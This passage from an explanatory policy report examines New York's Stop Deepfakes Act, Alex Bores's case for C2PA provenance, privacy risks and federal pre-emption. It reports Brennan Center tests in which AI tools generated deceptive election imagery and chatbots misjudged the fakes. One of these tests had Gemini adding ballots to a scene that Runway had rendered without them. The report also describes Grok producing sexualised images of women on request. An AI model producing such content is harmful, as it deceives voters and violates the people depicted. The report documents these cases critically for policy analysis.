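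Part of that objection could apply to the Stop Deepfakes Act, which has no exemption for art or satire. An AI-made scene from a fantasy film would need the same kind of record as a forged news clip. But a provenance record shows how a file was made, which suits fiction better than a warning that the contents may be wrong. Hochul is also less likely to reject the whole idea on those grounds because she has made a tagging proposal of her own.

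Hochul could instead ask for changes. In New York, a governor can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to amend it the next year, which is called a chapter amendment. She negotiated at least five of these in the batch of 61 bills she finished on 23 November, signing 40 and vetoing 21, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). A minimum size for platforms would be an obvious change to request.

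It is not clear whether that batch included any of Bores's bills. Clark lists Bores among the people in a newsletter that covered both the governor's decisions and upcoming Assembly hearings, so he could be listed for either. Another of his bills, on chatbots for minors, seems to have become law earlier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported its passage in June, and News 12's *Hochul signs bills to fight baby monitor hacking, AI chatbot dangers* (2026) reported the signing of a measure with matching contents on 29 October.

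As of early December 2026, there is no report that Hochul has signed or vetoed the Stop Deepfakes Act, and it is most likely still awaiting her decision. The delay is weak evidence of her intentions, because governors can ask the legislature to hold back bills until late in the year. On 4 November, 388 of the 759 bills passed in 2026 were still pending, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), by the public-interest group NYPIRG. On 24 November, as she signed a ban on toys with AI chatbots, Hochul said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026).

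The governor has until the end of the year to act on the bill, according to MultiState. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, so if she signed it on 31 December, its requirements would begin on 29 June 2027.

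## Bores's public case for provenance and how it stands up

Bores promoted provenance to a national audience while the Stop Deepfakes Act moved through the legislature. He entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. That December he told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that deepfakes are "a solvable problem", according to Smith's (2025) *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’*.

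Bores's campaign released an eight-point AI plan in February 2026. It called for standards that would let viewers trace the origins and editing history of AI-generated images, video and audio, according to *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, an NBC News report copied on NBC News Clone. He also wanted a national data privacy law and penalties for creating and distributing malicious deepfakes, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

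### Proving what is real

Bores warned in New York NOW's *How New York Plans to Tackle AI Image Manipulation* (2024) that detection would struggle to keep up with AI generators, and his warning has held up. Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools for spotting deepfakes, says fakes are now good enough to evade them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested tools that ordinary voters are more likely to use. Between February and August 2026, its researchers asked AI tools to make deceptive election images, video and audio. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The researchers then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making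 Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. The chatbots did much better with text. In another part of the study, all six chatbots tested consistently refused to endorse false election claims.

The test used general-purpose chatbots rather than specialist forensic software, so it doesn't show how well the best detectors work. It does suggest that provenance records are of little use if nobody reads them. The Brennan Center ran a follow-up test after California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI companies to attach provenance data, took effect on 2 August 2026. The chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. A chatbot could have recognised an image with an intact record by reading the record, so either the records were missing by the time the chatbots received the images or the chatbots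 didn't use them.

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, worked with the human rights group WITNESS to examine thirteen AI companies under the new rules. Compliance Week reported that several platforms did not yet have the required detection tools. Some of the companies had publicly committed to watermarking only after the California and European Union laws took effect. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bores's 2024 remark that "all of the big ones" already produced C2PA data, but they strengthen his case for a law, since some companies acted only when they had to.

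A Brennan Center example shows what provenance records could add. Researchers asked the video company Runway's tool for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, but it showed ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded the result to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots when asked. If both companies had attached C2PA records, a viewer could have seen that AI made the picture and that a second system altered it. But anyone trying to deceive voters could delete those records before posting the picture.

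Proving what is real is easier only when the person who made the recording wants to prove it and has the equipment. A candidate shown giving a speech she never gave has no authentic recording to offer. Her campaign could sign everything it publishes and disown the rest, which is roughly what Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology recommends in The American Prospect (2026). Harper also says this would help prevent campaigns from being deepfaked, which seems too hopeful, because a forger could present the fake as a bystander's phone video, which nobody would expect the campaign to have signed.

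Provenance is more useful against the opposite lie, when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake, because a signed recording would be harder to dismiss. An expert in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) called such false denials the bigger worry.

### The comparison with HTTPS

On *Odd Lots*, Bores compared C2PA to HTTPS, the standard that lets a browser verify a website's identity and encrypts the data they exchange. He argued that people once doubted consumers would trust the internet with their money, and that digital certificates helped change that. He said "basically [the] same technique works for images, video, and for audio". He wants people to be as suspicious of an image without a provenance record as they would be if their bank's website loaded without HTTPS.

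The certificate systems are similar by design, but a browser connects to the bank's own server, and the bank has good reason to keep its certificate working. A photograph reaches its viewer through editing programs, messaging apps and social networks, any of which can drop the provenance record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" strip Content Credentials, and treats the credentials as one safeguard to use alongside watermarks and other measures.

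Customers also know which bank they meant to visit, so the browser can check the certificate against the address. Someone looking at a picture of a flood usually doesn't know who should have signed it. Browsers check certificates automatically and warn users about problems, while a viewer typically has to click an icon to read a Content Credential. *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, a flyingpenguin blog post responding to Bores, calls his comparison lazy and says he misses the most important half of the problem.

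The comparison does hold in one respect that is less helpful to Bores. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a scam website, because HTTPS confirms the site's address, not whether its operator is honest. C2PA has the same limit, which the Center for Democracy and Technology calls a "validity gap", according to *Industrialized Deception* (2026).

Bores accepts that the comparison depends on adoption. "The challenge is the creator has to attach it," he said. His target is for 90 to 95 per cent of images to carry a record, so attaching one has to become the default.

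Adoption has grown since he set that target. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, and Google has since built the standard into its Pixel phones. Adobe includes it in its Creative Cloud software. OpenAI told WBUR (2025) that videos downloaded from Sora, its video app, carried both C2PA metadata and visible watermarks. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI content. The standard now covers live video streams, which matters for breaking news. But product launches don't show what share of images in circulation have a provenance record, and viewers will be able to check even fewer as long as uploading removes so many of the records.

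Even 95 per cent might not be enough. If 100 of 10,000 images are fakes with no record, and 95 per cent of the 9,900 genuine images have a record, then 495 genuine images lack one. An image with no record would then have about a 17 per cent chance of being fake. It would deserve more suspicion than the average image, but it would still probably be genuine. If only 90 per cent of genuine images had a record, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent.

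The result changes if fakes are common. Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If half of the 10,000 images were fakes with no record, and 95 per cent of the genuine ones still had a record, then about 95 per cent of the images without a record would be fake. In practice many fakes would come from generators that attach records, which would lower that figure. Bores's rule therefore works best where viewers already have good reason to be suspicious.

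Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has also said that people should no longer trust images and videos by default. The Verge's *Reality is losing the deepfake war* reports this and expresses doubt that metadata and labels can ever restore a shared sense of reality. One expert told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. During a long transition, that assumption would harm people with older phones, because their genuine pictures would look no different from forged ones.

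### Privacy and the anonymous source

In 2024 Bores told Pluribus News, "I don't think anyone opposes this. It's just getting the details right." He had some grounds for saying so, as an Adobe spokesperson welcomed the legislative interest in provenance. Bores also told New York NOW that Tech:NYC, which he said represents most of the social media companies, had asked at an Assembly hearing that September for a requirement to preserve provenance data. He said his plan "isn't an outside mandate" because industry had developed the standard. But the bills would have made a voluntary standard a legal duty, including for companies that had no part in writing it.

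Members of both parties in Congress also support the idea. S&P Global (2026) reported that two Democrats and a Republican reintroduced a bill in April 2026 that would require machine-readable disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up task forces to develop the technical standards. *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content*, from Rep. Gottheimer's office, describes another bipartisan group's proposal, the Spot the Fakes Act, which builds on C2PA.

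Privacy groups have raised the most serious objections, mostly to how provenance systems work rather than to the idea itself. Jameson Spivack of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, warned in a 2024 report that provenance requirements can expose sensitive personal information. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, points out that besides labeling content, C2PA produces data about content and its creators that any compatible system can collect and exchange.

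*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026 by WITNESS, a longtime supporter of provenance technology, describes seven ways that provenance systems could go wrong. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, quotes one scenario at length. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA editing software because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She then films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

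The case is hypothetical, but it could happen through a default setting the user doesn't know about, without a hacker or hostile government. WITNESS also describes how someone could combine locations, times and device details from months of published work to map a photographer's movements, even if no single file revealed much. Checking a record can also expose the viewer by creating a log of what they looked at.

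Bores responded to the privacy warnings by saying he shared the concern and would exempt personal information from what his legislation required companies to preserve. The Stop Deepfakes Act does this by excluding personal information from provenance data unless the user chooses to include it. A platform could therefore delete the filmmaker's name without breaking the law.

But the exclusion would not have protected her. It limits what the law requires companies to attach and preserve, but it doesn't stop editing software from adding more. Her software attached her name before any platform was involved, and she sent the clip straight to the press freedom group. If the group posted the clip, a platform might find it simplest to keep every record intact, including the one with her name. The platform might also argue that she chose to include her name because she left the setting on. The act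 doesn't specify whether accepting a default counts as a choice.

The act did not create this risk, since it doesn't require private photographers or filmmakers to sign genuine footage. WITNESS worries more about a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA records without understanding what other information they can contain. The carve-out at least suggests that the drafters had considered the problem.

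The harder problem is that his privacy promise conflicts with his 90 to 95 per cent goal. The filmmaker can protect herself by deleting the record, but Bores wants viewers to distrust footage without one, so her anonymous clip would become less believable as his plan succeeded. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes the kind of signature such a person would need. It would show that footage came from a member of a news agency's trusted network without letting even the agency identify which one, so nobody could force the agency to reveal the name. The act allows such a signature but doesn't require anyone to offer it.

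At the launch of the report, Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for matching safeguards, according to the group's *Trustworthy by Design*. So Bores was largely right that few people oppose the idea, but he made the remaining details sound easier than they are.

### Sexual deepfakes and federal pre-emption

A provenance record can show that a picture is fake, but the picture may still affect viewers who know this. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that voters who know an ad is synthetic may still feel negatively about the person it shows. Bores said on *Odd Lots* that some of the most damaging deepfakes are non-consensual sexual images, including those of school-age girls, and conceded that such images can harm their victims even when clearly labeled as fake.

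The misuse of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, illustrates his point. A guest on Science Friday described how users replied to women's photographs with public requests for Grok to show the women in revealing bikinis or sexual poses. Anyone reading the thread could see that AI had made the images, so readers would have learned nothing new from a C2PA record, and it would not have helped the women. At most, a record might help an investigator identify which company's system made an image after it had spread elsewhere.

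Bores therefore sees bans on harmful uses as a necessary addition to provenance. He argued on the podcast that a federal push to override state AI rules with federal law threatened state bans on deepfake pornography, including New York's.

In May 2025 President Trump signed a nationwide ban on non-consensual sexually explicit images, including AI forgeries. The Senate passed a second bill in January 2026 that would let victims sue the people who create such images, but the House had not acted on it when Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* was published, and there is no report that it has acted since. A broad pre-emption law would leave the federal ban in place, but if it also displaced state laws that let victims sue, some victims could lose their only way to claim damages from the person who made the image.

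As of early December 2026, there is no report that Congress has passed a general AI pre-emption law. In March the White House asked Congress to set a single national standard and pre-empt state AI regulation, but its recommendations do not have the force of law (PPC Land, 2026). State bans on sexual deepfakes remain enforceable. Whether they would survive a future federal law depends on its wording, which could include exceptions. Because child safety is among the White House's stated aims, Congress is less likely to displace laws protecting schoolgirls than laws about adults. State provenance rules may be more vulnerable to pre-emption because they regulate how AI companies and platforms design their products.

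Pre-emption also became an issue in Bores's congressional campaign. Leading the Future, a political group funded in part by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, spent heavily against him. In an early advert, the group said laws like his RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The advert targeted his frontier AI law, so it is not evidence that the group opposes provenance. But the same complaint could apply to the Stop Deepfakes Act, because the act covers small platforms that California's law exempts.

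Leading the Future says it supports a national framework. Bores said the group's backers "don't want a national standard" and mention one only to justify blocking the states, NBC News Clone reports. Bores also supports a national framework, but he wants states to keep legislating until Congress acts. He told New York NOW in 2024 that state legislators from around the country were meeting every two weeks to develop AI bills together, which would make a patchwork of state laws less likely.
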